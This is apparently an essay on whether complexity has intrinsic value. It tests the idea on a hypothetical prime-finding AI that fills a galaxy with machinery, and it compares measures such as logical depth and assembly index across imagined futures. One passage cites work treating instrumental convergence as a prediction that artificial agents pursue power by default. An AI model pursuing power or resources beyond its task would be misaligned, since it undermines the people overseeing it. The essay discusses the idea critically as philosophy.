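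The philosopher Luciano Floridi sets a much lower threshold for moral worth. Ethicists have gradually extended moral concern from humans to animals and then to all living things, and he argues there is no good reason to stop at life. Anything that exists can be described as an informational object, a bundle of data with a certain structure. Floridi holds that every such object has a minimal moral worth, which other considerations can override. He calls the destruction or corruption of these objects "entropy", a different concept from entropy in physics, and thinks people should avoid causing it.

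In a 1999 paper, Floridi imagines a boy who amuses himself by breaking the windscreens of abandoned cars in a dump, which nobody will ever use again. Floridi thinks the boy still does something wrong, and that theories that consider only people or living things have trouble explaining why. The case resembles Routley's last man and has the same weakness. The boy may seem at fault because he enjoys destruction. The philosopher Philip Brey argued in 2008 that Floridi had given no convincing reason to think everything has intrinsic value. Brey suggested that many lifeless things deserve respect because of what they mean, or could mean, to people.

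Floridi's view also gives Tyler only limited support. If every structured thing has some worth, so do the planets of an empty galaxy, and the prime-finder would dismantle many of them to build its collectors. Whether this increased or reduced the total worth would depend on how much more worth a computer has than the rocks used to make it, and Floridi offers no scale for comparing them.

The physicist Freeman Dyson applied a related idea to the whole universe. In *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), he proposed a "principle of maximum diversity", under which the laws of nature and the initial conditions make the universe as interesting as possible. Life is possible but not too easy, and whenever things become dull, something turns up to disturb them. Dyson clearly welcomed this, but the principle is a guess about what the universe is like. Even if it is true, it doesn't follow that diversity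 is good, and Dyson himself warned that maximum diversity often brings maximum stress. In an earlier lecture on the far future, he hoped for an ever-growing domain of "life, consciousness, and memory", so the future he wanted included conscious experience, not just complex machinery.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil tells a similar story. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to a final stage in which intelligence spreads through the matter and energy of the cosmos. He sees evolution as moving towards greater complexity, as well as greater knowledge, beauty, creativity and love. Solis is more wary of such forecasts, because every large increase in complexity, such as the change from foraging to farming, has brought unexpected problems.

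Kurzweil's list mixes complexity with goods that people would want anyway. A galaxy with complexity and knowledge but no love or beauty would meet only part of his ideal. His account suggests that complexity is one good among several, or perhaps a sign of the others, and he gives little reason to think it would be enough alone.

### Turning universal means into final ends

In 2008 a blogger called Roko reached a conclusion close to Tyler's through a different argument. Agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as creativity. Roko proposed that people should adopt these things as final goals, and called them "universal instrumental values".

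*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats instrumental convergence as a basis for predicting what agents will do. Roko went well beyond this by adding that what helps with almost any aim is worth having for its own sake. On this view, the prime-finder's galaxy would be nearly ideal because, apart from the primes, it is full of energy collectors, computers and scientific knowledge, which almost any agent would want.

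Richard Hollerith, another blogger, had a similar scheme called "goal system zero". It aims first to make the process that carries out goals more secure and robust, probably by sending machines out from Earth in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light and by making vast computations possible. It also aims to improve that process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. An agent following this scheme would prepare to do anything without ever having to choose what to do.

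These schemes appeal to people who think that human goals are arbitrary. A list of human goods, such as health, pleasure and friendship, can look like one species' tastes, whereas "what almost every agent would want" sounds more objective. Evolution also provides a precedent, since it led people to want food, sex and status for their own sake when these had been means to reproduction. Perhaps other means should become ends in the same way.

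Yudkowsky replied that no action is useful to every possible agent, because for any button there is a possible mind that wants above all not to press it. Roko could ask what *most* possible agents would do, but then he would need a way to weight them. (Tyler made the same complaint about *Value is Fragile* a few months later.) The more serious problem is that someone can pursue a means with no end. Most agents find travel useful, but someone who made it a final goal would drive around with no destination. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had listed creativity and left out driving because creativity already appealed to him, which would mean that Roko had chosen by human taste.

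He also challenged the claim to objectivity. "How many agents would do this?" has a single correct answer once someone has fixed the weighting and the categories, but so does "How much health is there in this region?" once someone has defined health. The prime-loving species in Yudkowsky's parable can ask an equally objective question, whether a heap of 91 pebbles is correct. It isn't, because 91 is 7 × 13. Objectivity therefore gives no reason to prefer Roko's question to the others. A paperclip maximiser could agree that most agents value travel and still see no reason to want travel for its own sake.

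Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Lost Purposes*, where he imagines someone who is paid every time they open a car door and doesn't care whether the driver reaches the shop. A thing's instrumental value depends entirely on the value of what the thing leads to. If a prime is worth nothing, a telescope whose only use is to help find primes gets no value from that use. The telescope might still be valuable for another reason, but Roko's argument doesn't include one.

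One reader objected that destroying every agent with different goals would also be useful to most agents, but would not be right. Tyler answered that animals rarely do this because it takes too much effort. Another reader pointed out that an agent that maximizes pleasure and one that maximizes suffering would each want power for itself but not for the other. Roko replied that he had meant agents considered one at a time. That answers the objection to the prediction, but it makes the moral claim less attractive, because a value that each agent holds only on its own behalf gives them nothing to agree about.

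After some thought, Roko accepted most of Yudkowsky's criticism, including the point that finding universal values compelling is itself a preference. He still thought the project usefully expressed a theme in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology. He also said he would not write these values, or any other brand new philosophical idea, into an AI's goals, because that would be far too dangerous. He wanted AI builders to concentrate on the values people already have.

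Tyler later defended a more modest version, arguing that human values are already fairly close to the universal means because natural selection produced them. Tyler added that people may have to give up a few things they value now to avoid losing many more later, for example to unknown aliens. Someone replied that filling the future with means is no use if one almost never gets what they are for, and Tyler agreed. This version may be good advice, but it recommends technology and power as protection for other things. On this view, the prime-finder's machinery has no value unless it protects something worth having.

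None of these arguments is about complexity itself, either. An agent will usually choose a simple machine over a complicated one if both work equally well. Even if universally useful things were good in themselves, complexity would be good only as far as it was useful.

### Complexity gained through cruelty

In a discussion of boredom, Tyler wrote that human civilisation maximises entropy, which hardly seemed more interesting than paperclips. Another commenter took this to mean that entropy was a proper goal, and asked whether anyone should torture fifty children to death in front of sadistic aliens if the aliens would blow up a distant star in return. The explosion would greatly increase the entropy of the universe, and the star is too far away for it to harm any living thing.

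Tyler at first replied that blowing up a star was a poor way to increase entropy, because it might destroy living systems that would have produced more. This horrified the other commenter, since it seemed to leave open whether Tyler would support blowing up a star if that did produce more entropy. Tyler then explained that the remark about entropy was a description of how ecosystems behave, not a recommendation, and was meant to show that processes with simple targets can produce vast complexity.

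If Tyler was only describing, the dilemma doesn't apply to his claim, but his claim also leaves open whether the prime-finder's galaxy is good. The other commenter noticed that Tyler had also said a civilisation without enough boredom would be "screwed-up", which does sound like a value judgement. The commenter thought that people want a complex future only because they want many different things, and getting them all produces complexity as a by-product.

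Entropy is also a bad stand-in for complexity, because a gas at maximum entropy is uniform and dull. In a fairer test, the aliens would offer to fill a dead galaxy with intricate, unconscious machinery. Vidal and Delahaye could object that torture damages the rich structure of a human being, but fifty children contain a limited amount of structure, and a galaxy has room for far more. If complexity is sufficient for value and more is always better, then one should accept the offer for some amount of machinery, which is a strong reason to reject that view.

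Counting complexity as one good among several doesn't automatically avoid the problem. Suppose the machinery around one star is worth only a billionth as much as sparing one child. The machinery around 10¹¹ stars would then be worth as much as sparing a hundred children, and the aliens ask for only fifty. To refuse, one has to limit how much value complexity can add or hold that some acts are wrong whatever they produce. Theories of welfare have a similar problem, because a huge number of mild pleasures might also outweigh the torture, though those pleasures would at least benefit somebody. If complexity is only a sign that other goods are usually present, refusing is easy to justify, because this machinery comes without them.

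### An intricate weapon

Vidal and Delahaye mention weapons only to show that price and ethical value can differ. They say a lethal weapon may be expensive but will rarely have much ethical value. They don't explain how this follows from their theory. A guided missile has thousands of finely adjusted parts and a long history of research behind it, so it should be deep. Their best answer is probably that the missile threatens to destroy more complexity than it contains, which would violate the duty to promote whatever preserves complexity.

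That answer works for a missile aimed at a city. But two weapons could do the same damage, one a crude bomb and the other intricately engineered. If complexity is enough to make something valuable, the world with the intricate weapon is better. Many people would say the intricacy makes no difference, and some would think it makes things worse because so much skill went into killing.

Someone who counts complexity as one good among several can accept either reaction. They might admire the engineering a little while thinking the weapon terrible overall, as visitors to a military museum often do. Or they could borrow Moore's idea that a combination can have a value of its own, and hold that ingenuity used for murder adds something bad. If the second reaction is right, though, complexity isn't always even slightly good, and its value depends on what it is for. The prime-finder's machinery would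 escape that objection because its purpose is harmless, but it might still have little value because that purpose is also pointless.

The view that complexity is usually a sign of other things people value explains both reactions fairly well. Intricate objects normally show that their makers had skill, patience and knowledge, which people admire. When the object is a weapon, people can admire the engineers' abilities and regret what the engineers used them for.

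### A disease

Vidal and Delahaye think that members of an endangered species deserve special protection, because nobody could recover their complexity if the species disappeared. Taken alone, that principle would also protect the last known stocks of the smallpox virus, which laboratories in the United States and Russia hold. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century before the World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980.

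They could reply that scientists have recorded the virus's genetic sequence, and that this record preserves most of the information. They could also weigh the virus against what it would destroy. Solis builds this weighing into the theory by protecting only complexity that is *net positive*. This excludes complex systems that do too much harm to others to be worth keeping, such as a virus that kills people and disrupts societies.

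But the test considers only harm to complexity, and a disease might increase complexity overall. Malaria is a better example than smallpox. The parasite has an elaborate life cycle in mosquitoes and humans, and over thousands of years human populations have evolved various genetic defences against it, including the sickle-cell trait. It also kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. Malaria might still reduce complexity overall, but nobody needs to know whether it does to want it eradicated.

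This is hard to explain if complexity is sufficient for value, but easy if complexity is one good among several, because the deaths and suffering outweigh any value in the parasite's life cycle. *Value Theory* (2014) argues more generally for a view with many goods, on the grounds that there is an immense variety of plausible intrinsic values and that wanting a tidy theory can't justify ignoring the compelling ones. Someone who thinks complexity is merely a sign of value can reach the same verdict on malaria without attributing any value to the parasite.

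### Two identical libraries

Vidal and Delahaye point out that two identical books in a library have almost the same depth together as one has alone, because once one has been produced, producing the other takes very little extra work. They list five ways to combine the complexity of separate things: take the depth of everything together, add the separate depths, multiply them, count only the poorest component, or count only the richest. They think there are arguments for each, and they don't choose.

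The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a country can have either two identical libraries, each with a depth of 10, or two different ones, with depths of 10 and 6. Assume the different libraries have nothing in common, so their combined depth is 16.

| Method | Identical libraries (10 and 10) | Different libraries (10 and 6) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of everything together | about 10 | 16 | Different |
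| Sum of the separate depths | 20 | 16 | Identical |
| Poorest component | 10 | 6 | Identical |
| Richest component | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Product of the depths | 100 | 60 | Identical |

If we add up the depth of each thing separately, the easiest way to improve the world is to copy whatever is already complex. That seems wrong for libraries. A second copy of a collection is useful because it serves readers in another town and protects against fire. If each library independently has a 1% chance of burning down in a given century, a second copy reduces the chance of losing the collection from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. But a third or a thousandth copy that nobody reads adds almost nothing. Measuring the depth of everything together supports this conclusion, and so does the view that complexity is only a sign of other goods.

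People are different from libraries. Imagine two people with identical memories and personalities, living in identical rooms. Nearly everyone would consider killing one of them a serious loss, because each has a life to lose. But the two together have hardly more depth than one, so if depth determined value, the killing would destroy almost nothing of value. If complexity is sufficient for value, one rule has to cover both cases, and it will give the wrong answer about either the libraries or the people. If complexity is one good among several, it can count once for each kind of thing while welfare counts once for each individual.

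If the prime-finder builds a research station of the same design at each of 10¹¹ stars, adding up the separate depths gives the galaxy 10¹¹ times the value of one station, but the depth of everything together may be little more than that of a single station. The stations would not be exactly alike, because each would test different numbers. The value of the galaxy's complexity then depends on whether testing different numbers is enough to make a station a new kind of thing.

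## Which measures of complexity could rank futures?

A research station that tests new numbers with an old method might add a great deal of complexity to a galaxy or almost none, depending on how complexity is defined. Scientists have devised many definitions to compress messages, detect life or describe mixing fluids, but none of the best-known ones was originally meant for ranking futures. Okamoto (2019), in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*, reports that researchers still have no agreed measure of organised complexity, the kind that living things and machines seem to have and a box of gas doesn't.

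Most of the measures apply to strings of 0s and 1s, so anyone scoring a galaxy must first describe it in bits. After that, the score does not depend on the observer, unlike compression progress, which depends on what the observer has already learned.

### Surprise and description length

Claude Shannon introduced *entropy* in 1948 to work out how many binary digits it takes to transmit messages. If a source produces message x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

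H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a race between eight horses. The first four have winning chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the rest have 1/64 each. A good code uses one binary digit for the favourite and six for each of the last four horses, and identifies the winner in two digits on average. If all eight horses were equally likely to win, it would take three.

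Entropy is easy to calculate from known probabilities, but it describes a source of messages, not a single object. A galaxy's history happens once, so anyone scoring it must decide which other histories were possible and how likely each was.

Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem because it applies to single objects. The complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it,

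K(x) = min{ |p| : U(p) = x }

where U is a general-purpose computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits. The choice of computer hardly matters for long strings, since a translator of fixed length lets one computer run another's programs. No program can calculate K for every string, but a compression program such as gzip gives an upper limit.

Both measures give their highest scores to noise. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. A string of coin tosses will therefore almost always have a K close to the maximum. Okamoto imagines a chimpanzee hitting keys at random. A thousand characters of its typing would score higher than a thousand characters of Shakespeare, because the patterns in English make a shorter program possible.

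### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, wanted a measure that gives low scores to both noise and monotony. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), he treats the shortest program for an object as the most plausible explanation of it. The program's running time, called logical depth, is then the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. Vidal and Delahaye use logical depth to measure value.

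The running time of the very shortest program is too unstable to use, as Bennett recognised. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes three tentative definitions that he worked through before he settled on a fourth. Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2017), in *On the rate of decrease in logical depth*, use a version with an allowance of b bits:

depth_b(x) = min{ running time of p : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(p) + b }

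Here K(p) is the length of the shortest program that prints p, so the formula ignores any program that can be compressed by more than b bits. The allowance b is the *significance level*. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for some strings, raising b by 1 reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function of the string's length. A depth score therefore means little without its significance level. Bennett interprets the level as strength of evidence. If every quick program for an object can be compressed by at least 20 bits, believing that the object had a quick origin is like believing that a fair coin came up tails 20 times in a row, which has a chance of about one in a million.

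A random string is shallow because a program that contains the string and prints it is about as short as any. A string of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, suggests that the second million digits of π might be deep, since the obvious short program has to compute the first million as well. Nobody has proved that they are.

Depth obeys a *slow-growth law*. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett's example is a flask of sterile broth. Adding a single bacterium makes the contents far deeper, because bacteria took a very long time to evolve, but the billions of descendants that soon fill the flask add very little depth.

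Bennett also told an audience that he had found a beer-can pull-tab on the ground outside their hotel. A pull-tab is so implausible without a civilisation to make it that it probably made the ground nearly as deep as the civilisation. Someone asked how the beer can compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada. Bennett thought the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much".

Like Kolmogorov complexity, depth is uncomputable. With enormous effort, someone could prove that a particular string is deep, but there is no general way to prove that a string is shallow, because an unknown short program might produce it very slowly.

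### Separating pattern from noise

Another approach counts only the part of a description that captures regularities. Kolmogorov suggested an early version, *sophistication*. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, define it by describing a string x in two stages. The first stage describes a set S that contains x, and the second picks x out of the set. With a small allowance c,

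soph_c(x) = min{ K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

For a random string, S can be the set of all strings of that length, which has a very short description. For a string of zeros, S can contain that string alone. Both strings therefore score low.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed *effective complexity*, which uses a probability distribution E in place of the set. In *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) define it as the smallest K(E) for which x is a typical outcome of E and K(E) + H(E) is close to K(x). They prove that random strings score low, that some strings score nearly as high as their length allows, and that any string scoring above a certain threshold must be astronomically deep.

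But Aaronson explains in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that sophistication has a serious problem in a universe with simple laws. Suppose the universe starts in a simple state and follows simple rules, with some chance events. Let S be the set of states it could have reached after t steps. Describing S takes only the rules, the starting state and the number t, which is about log₂ t bits long. The actual state is nearly always a typical member of S, so its sophistication almost never exceeds log₂ t plus a constant.

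This bound is tiny even for a galaxy. Ten billion years is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times (the shortest interval that present physics can describe), and log₂ of that is about 202. Everything a civilisation built in that time would add about 202 bits to the constant, which is roughly the size of 25 characters of text.

Aaronson proposed limiting the running time of the programs. A program then doesn't have time to describe a city by simulating the universe from the beginning, so it has to describe the streets directly. He conjectured that this version of the measure would be low at first, high in the middle and low at the end, but he had no proof. Aaronson and colleagues also knew of no efficient way to approximate the measure.

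### Energy, function and assembly

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses a much simpler quantity, *energy rate density*, to trace the growth of complexity from stars to societies. It is the power P that flows through a system divided by its mass m:

Φ = P/m

Power per kilogram puts the Sun, a human body and a human brain in a plausible order of complexity, at about 0.0002, 1.4 and 14 watts per kilogram. But by the same measure, an 1,800-watt hairdryer that weighs half a kilogram ranks above all three, at 3,600 watts per kilogram, about 250 times the figure for a brain.

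In *Organized Complexity* (2016), Delahaye and Vidal object that energy can produce rich or poor interactions. A compact disc player does much less computing per unit of energy than a laptop, and newer processors use less energy for the same calculation.

Energy rate density also doesn't distinguish between different uses of a galaxy. An uninhabited galaxy, one used to find primes and one full of poets could all have the same stars, and so the same power, mass and score. Someone could measure only the machines, but the result would then depend on where they drew the boundary between the machines and the rest of the galaxy.

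*Functional information*, which the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues developed, depends on what a thing does. If F is the fraction of possible arrangements that perform some function at least as well as this one, the functional information is

I = −log₂ F

If one molecule in a million can do a certain job, a molecule that does it has about 20 bits of functional information. Hazen and Michael Wong have proposed a law under which functional information tends to increase, which the physicist Sean Carroll describes as a conjecture that holds only under certain conditions. Functional information is hard to use for ranking futures because someone has to choose the function. The prime-finder's archive gets the highest possible score if the function is to list primes correctly, and zero if it is to keep children healthy.

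The *assembly index* comes from the search for life on other planets. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) defines it as the smallest number of steps needed to build an object by joining two pieces at a time, with anything already made available for reuse. The word BANANA takes four steps: make NA, make BA, join them into BANA, and add NA again. For molecules, the steps are chemical bonds, and chemists can estimate the index in the laboratory without knowing the molecule's structure. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) treats many copies of an object with a high index as strong evidence of selection, because complicated objects rarely form more than once by chance.

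In 2023, Abhishek Sharma, Leroy Cronin and colleagues combined the two quantities in one formula,

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1)/N

where aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is the number of copies and N is the total number of objects. Take 100 objects, each with an index of 20. If they are all identical, A is about 4.8 × 10⁸. If there are ten copies each of ten kinds, A is slightly lower, at 4.4 × 10⁸. If every object is unique, A is zero. That may be reasonable for detecting life, but a ranking of futures based on A would prefer a warehouse of one product to a museum.

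Critics also doubt that the index is new. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that the index is equivalent to a family of compression methods from the 1970s, now used in ZIP files. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) adds that ordinary compressors separate organic from inorganic compounds at least as well on the same data.

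A later proof supports part of this criticism. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) shows that a string's index equals the size of the smallest grammar that generates it, which is a form of compression, and that finding the index is NP-complete, or among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. ZIP compression is fast, so it could always match the exact index only if every such problem had a fast solution. The critics are therefore right that the index measures compression, but "equivalent" is probably too strong.

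### Four futures

Suppose that a string of 3 × 10¹³ bits, or nearly four terabytes, describes each of four futures.

- The uniform gas: the bits record the exact positions of some of its atoms, and look like coin tosses.
- The galaxy of identical paperclips: a design of a million bits, repeated 30 million times.
- The archive of the first 10¹² primes: one bit for each whole number up to 3 × 10¹³, with a 1 if the number is prime.
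- The record of a varied civilisation: its books, pictures, music and measurements. Assume that a good compressor could reduce it to a third of its length.

| Measure | Uniform gas | Identical paperclips | First 10¹² primes | Varied civilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy, from the share of 1s | About 3 × 10¹³ bits (proved) | At most 3 × 10¹³ bits (proved) | 6.3 × 10¹² bits (proved) | High (judgement) |
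| Kolmogorov complexity | About 3 × 10¹³ bits (proved) | At most about 10⁶ bits (proved) | At most a few thousand bits (proved) | About 10¹³ bits (judgement) |
| Logical depth | Low (proved) | Possibly high (judgement) | At most about 10¹⁴ steps (proved) | High (judgement) |
| Sophistication, no time limit | Near zero (proved) | At most about 10⁶ bits (proved) | At most a few thousand bits (proved) | A constant plus about 202 bits (proved for simple laws and a simple start) |
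| Sophistication, with a time limit | Low (judgement) | Low (judgement) | Uncertain (judgement) | High (judgement) |
| Energy rate density | Zero at equilibrium (proved) | Near zero (judgement) | Near zero once stored (judgement) | High while the civilisation is active (judgement) |
| Assembly formula | About 1 (proved) | High (judgement) | Zero for a single copy (proved) | Zero for unique works, high for mass-produced goods (judgement) |

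The proofs about the random gas hold for nearly all strings of that kind. The entry for the depth of the primes assumes a significance level about equal to the length of the program that lists them.

Two of these measures can give very different values for the prime archive. About one bit in 30 is a 1, and someone who knew only that would estimate an entropy of 0.21 bits per bit, or 6.3 × 10¹² bits in total. But a program of a few thousand bits can print the archive exactly, using the sieve of Eratosthenes.

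The sieve takes far longer to run than its length suggests. It crosses out each number about three times on average, for a total of about 10¹⁴ steps. But it takes that long mainly because the archive is large. Printing 3 × 10¹³ zeros would take 3 × 10¹³ steps, so the archive is only a few times deeper than a blank one of the same size.

*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2024) explains that an infinite sequence is *strongly deep* only if no computable time limit is enough to generate it from near-shortest programs. Bennett proved that no computable sequence is strongly deep, and the primes are computable. Vidal and Delahaye's use of the primes as an example of depth therefore needs qualifying, because a short program takes a long time to list a great many primes, but not a long time relative to the length of the list.

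The largest known prime does even worse. In binary, 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1 is a row of 136,279,841 ones. A program can print that row in a fraction of a second, and needs only 28 bits to specify the number of ones. The prime contains almost no evidence of the thousands of processors used to find it.

A list of the exponents, by contrast, might be the deepest thing the prime-finder ever made. Using all the galaxy's energy, the present method could reach exponents of about 7 × 10²⁵. Mathematicians expect about 150 Mersenne primes up to that point, and their exponents would fill about 6,600 bits, less than a kilobyte. A much shorter program could find them all, but with known methods it would take about 4 × 10⁷⁷ steps.

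Nobody has proved that the file is deep, and someone might still discover a faster test for primes. That discovery would be a major advance in number theory, but it would also show that the file was never as deep as it seemed. Anyone who valued the file for its depth would therefore have to count the discovery as bad news.

### The final state and the whole history

A galaxy's final state may contain little information about its history. If two galaxies both end as cold, uniform gas, any measure of the final state gives them the same score, even if only one ever contained a civilisation.

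Aaronson and colleagues studied how complexity might rise and fall in a simpler case, a cup of coffee with cream on top. Cream and coffee are easy to describe before they mix and after they have mixed completely, but halfway through there may be swirls and tendrils that are harder to describe. Entropy rises the whole time, so it can't measure a kind of complexity that peaks in the middle.

Their model is a square grid with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, the computer swaps a random neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles. To measure complexity, the researchers blurred the picture by averaging nearby cells, sorted the averages into a few shades and compressed the result with gzip. The compressed file size rose and then fell. Its peak was roughly proportional to the width of the grid, and the time to reach the peak was proportional to the number of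 particles.

The reported peak was probably an error. Within days, the mathematician Brent Werness found a serious problem, which Aaronson explains in an update to his blog post *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*. An earlier theorem implies that this model never becomes complex in the middle. The rise probably came from rounding at the border between cream and coffee, where small fluctuations push cells from one shade to the next. Particles that wander at random produce a smooth blur, so tendrils need something more than random motion, and Carroll admitted that he had poked the coffee in his photographs with a spoon.

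The correction affects the example but not the general idea, since stars and living things did appear between a smooth early universe and the empty one that physicists expect. But anyone who ranks futures has to choose how to score the curve. Suppose one civilisation has a complexity of 10 for a billion years, another has a complexity of 2 for a hundred billion, and both end as gas. The first has the higher peak, the second has 20 times the total over time, and both have the same complexity at the end.

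Logical depth does not avoid this choice. A deep object contains evidence of its past, but that evidence can outlast everything that made the past worthwhile. Delahaye and Vidal say that a body has almost the same depth just after death as just before. By the same reasoning, a galaxy in which everyone died yesterday is about as deep as one in which everyone is still alive, and its depth falls only as the ruins decay.

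Other measures depend on how a state formed. Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed *thermodynamic depth*, which is the entropy produced in reaching a state. Bennett points out that an old igneous rock would score highly because a lot of heat flowed as it formed, even though a computer could probably reproduce the result quickly.

*Light-cone complexity* measures how much information a place's past carries about its future. Aaronson and colleagues show that it can stay high even when little is happening. If coffee and cream have mixed completely and only one particle moves at each step, the past predicts the near future very well because almost nothing changes. An untouched warehouse of random numbers would also score highly.

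### How closely to look

The gas in the table gets a high Kolmogorov complexity because its string records individual atoms. If a string for the same gas recorded only the average density in each cubic metre, every entry would be equal and the complexity would be close to zero.

Paperclips look far more complex when described in finer detail. A one-gram steel paperclip has about 10²² atoms, all vibrating and slightly out of place, so the clips aren't identical at that level of detail. If recording the state of the atoms took one bit each, a single paperclip would need a billion times as many bits as the compressed record of the varied civilisation.

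Carroll accepts that complexity depends on *coarse-graining*, which means treating arrangements that look alike on a large scale as the same. He compares it to entropy, which physicists also define this way and still find useful. Aaronson and colleagues add that some coarse-grainings are more natural than others. Averaging over nearby regions makes sense because forces act between neighbouring particles and large features are easier to see than small ones. In the discussion after Bennett's talk, the physicist Wojciech Zurek argued that observers who can communicate easily will agree about which coarse-grainings are simple.

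This defence works well for coffee, whose interesting features are visible to the naked eye. It helps less with a galaxy, because there is no obvious scale at which to compare civilisations. At a resolution of one light year, the prime-finder's galaxy and a galaxy of poets might both look like a faint infrared glow. At one metre, one might see computers in the first and theatres in the second. At the scale of atoms, heat would obscure the difference.

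Measures of process have the same problem. *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* (Crutchfield and Shalizi, 1998) objects that thermodynamic depth depends on which large-scale states someone chooses to distinguish. The assembly index also requires a choice of basic parts, such as atoms, letters or bricks.

The score can depend on where one draws the boundary. Bennett describes combining a deep string with random bits by flipping each digit of the string where the corresponding random bit is 1. The result looks random, and so do the bits used to scramble it, but anyone who has both can recover the original. If a civilisation kept these two files at opposite ends of the galaxy, someone who scored each region separately would find only random data.

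### Does nature already compute as much?

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that almost every process that isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. Wolfram's "principle of computational equivalence" is a reason to doubt that technology adds much complexity.

His favourite examples are rows of black and white cells that follow a fixed rule. In one called Rule 110, each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, yet Matthew Cook proved that it can run any computer program. If such a simple rule is enough, flowing water and burning stars may be capable of equally sophisticated computation. The prime-finder would then replace one sophisticated computation with another.

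The argument is even stronger if one counts raw activity. The Sun has about 10⁵⁷ atomic nuclei. If each collided with something only a billion times a second, 10¹¹ Suns would have about 3 × 10⁹⁴ collisions in ten billion years. That is nearly 10¹⁷ times the number of bits that could be erased with the energy of the galaxy's starlight. The prime-finder's calculations would add almost nothing to this total, so its galaxy would score about the same as the empty one, which has the same stars.

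Bennett's work contains a reply, although he wasn't writing about futures. A system's ability to run any program doesn't show that anything complex has happened in it. Even a single particle bouncing around a suitable box can run any program. With the right starting position, the particle would enter a certain region only if White has a winning strategy in chess, but hardly anyone would call the box a chess player while the particle was just bouncing around.

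Delahaye and Vidal add that early cosmic processes had little or no memory. Hydrogen atoms are all alike, whatever has happened to them, so nothing builds on earlier results. DNA, writing and computers preserve earlier results, so later work can build on them. Bennett similarly contrasts the Sun, whose turbulence probably wipes out most details of its past quickly, with the Earth, where fossils preserve some of the past.

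This reply is persuasive but incomplete. Wolfram also thinks that many natural processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to follow every step. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) explores possible links between this idea and logical depth. If a storm is irreducible and keeps traces of its past, it could be deep too. Bennett left open whether Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has lasted for centuries, contains evidence of a complicated history.

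The reply also creates a problem for Tyler, whose defence of the prime-finder was mainly about its activity. A measure that counts everything that happens favours stars over technology. Counting only what a process preserves reverses that ranking, but it gives no weight to a brilliant search that leaves no trace, and it may rank a small file of exponents above all the fleets and foundries.

### Agreement with common judgement

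Most people would probably put the varied civilisation first and the gas last, with the paperclips and primes somewhere between. Kolmogorov complexity fails to match this ranking because it puts the gas first. The assembly formula could put the paperclips first. Logical depth and time-limited sophistication probably put the civilisation first. A 2014 proposal would have agents maximise a relative form of logical depth.

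Even when depth ranks futures in the right order, the gaps between them may be wrong. If Bennett is right about the pull-tab, a single paperclip contains evidence of most of the evolution and industry that came before it. The paperclip galaxy could then be nearly as deep as the varied civilisation, although most people would think it far worse.

The agreement is also partly by design. Okamoto starts with a list of tests, which include low scores for simple and random things and high scores for organised ones such as Shakespeare's writing. Bennett rejects several candidates because they conflict with what seems complex. These are sensible ways to develop a definition, but if a measure was designed to rank libraries above noise, the fact that it does so is little extra evidence in its favour.

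Four cases are also too few for a serious test. They can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a measure that ordered them at random would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the expected order. Among ten such measures, the chance of at least one match is about 35%. Researchers can choose among many more than ten combinations of measure, level of detail and period of history.

The most important entries in the table are also judgements. Nobody has calculated the depth of a civilisation's record. People expect it to be high because they already think of civilisations as rich and eventful, so the high rating is not independent evidence that depth tracks what they value.

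People may also rank the civilisation first for reasons unrelated to complexity. If its inhabitants were miserable, their record could be just as deep, but many people would no longer rank that future first.

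## Is a future interesting in itself, or only to someone?

A file has the same logical depth no matter who reads it, but it can fascinate one reader and bore another. If interest always depends on a reader, nobody can rank futures by how interesting they are without first deciding whose interest counts.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a precise version of this view. He argues that data interests an observer for as long as the observer is learning to describe it in fewer bits. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits the observer needs to describe a record h with a method p, counting the bits that describe the method. When the observer replaces an old method p₁ with a better one p₂, the interest is

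I = C(p₁, h) − C(p₂, h)

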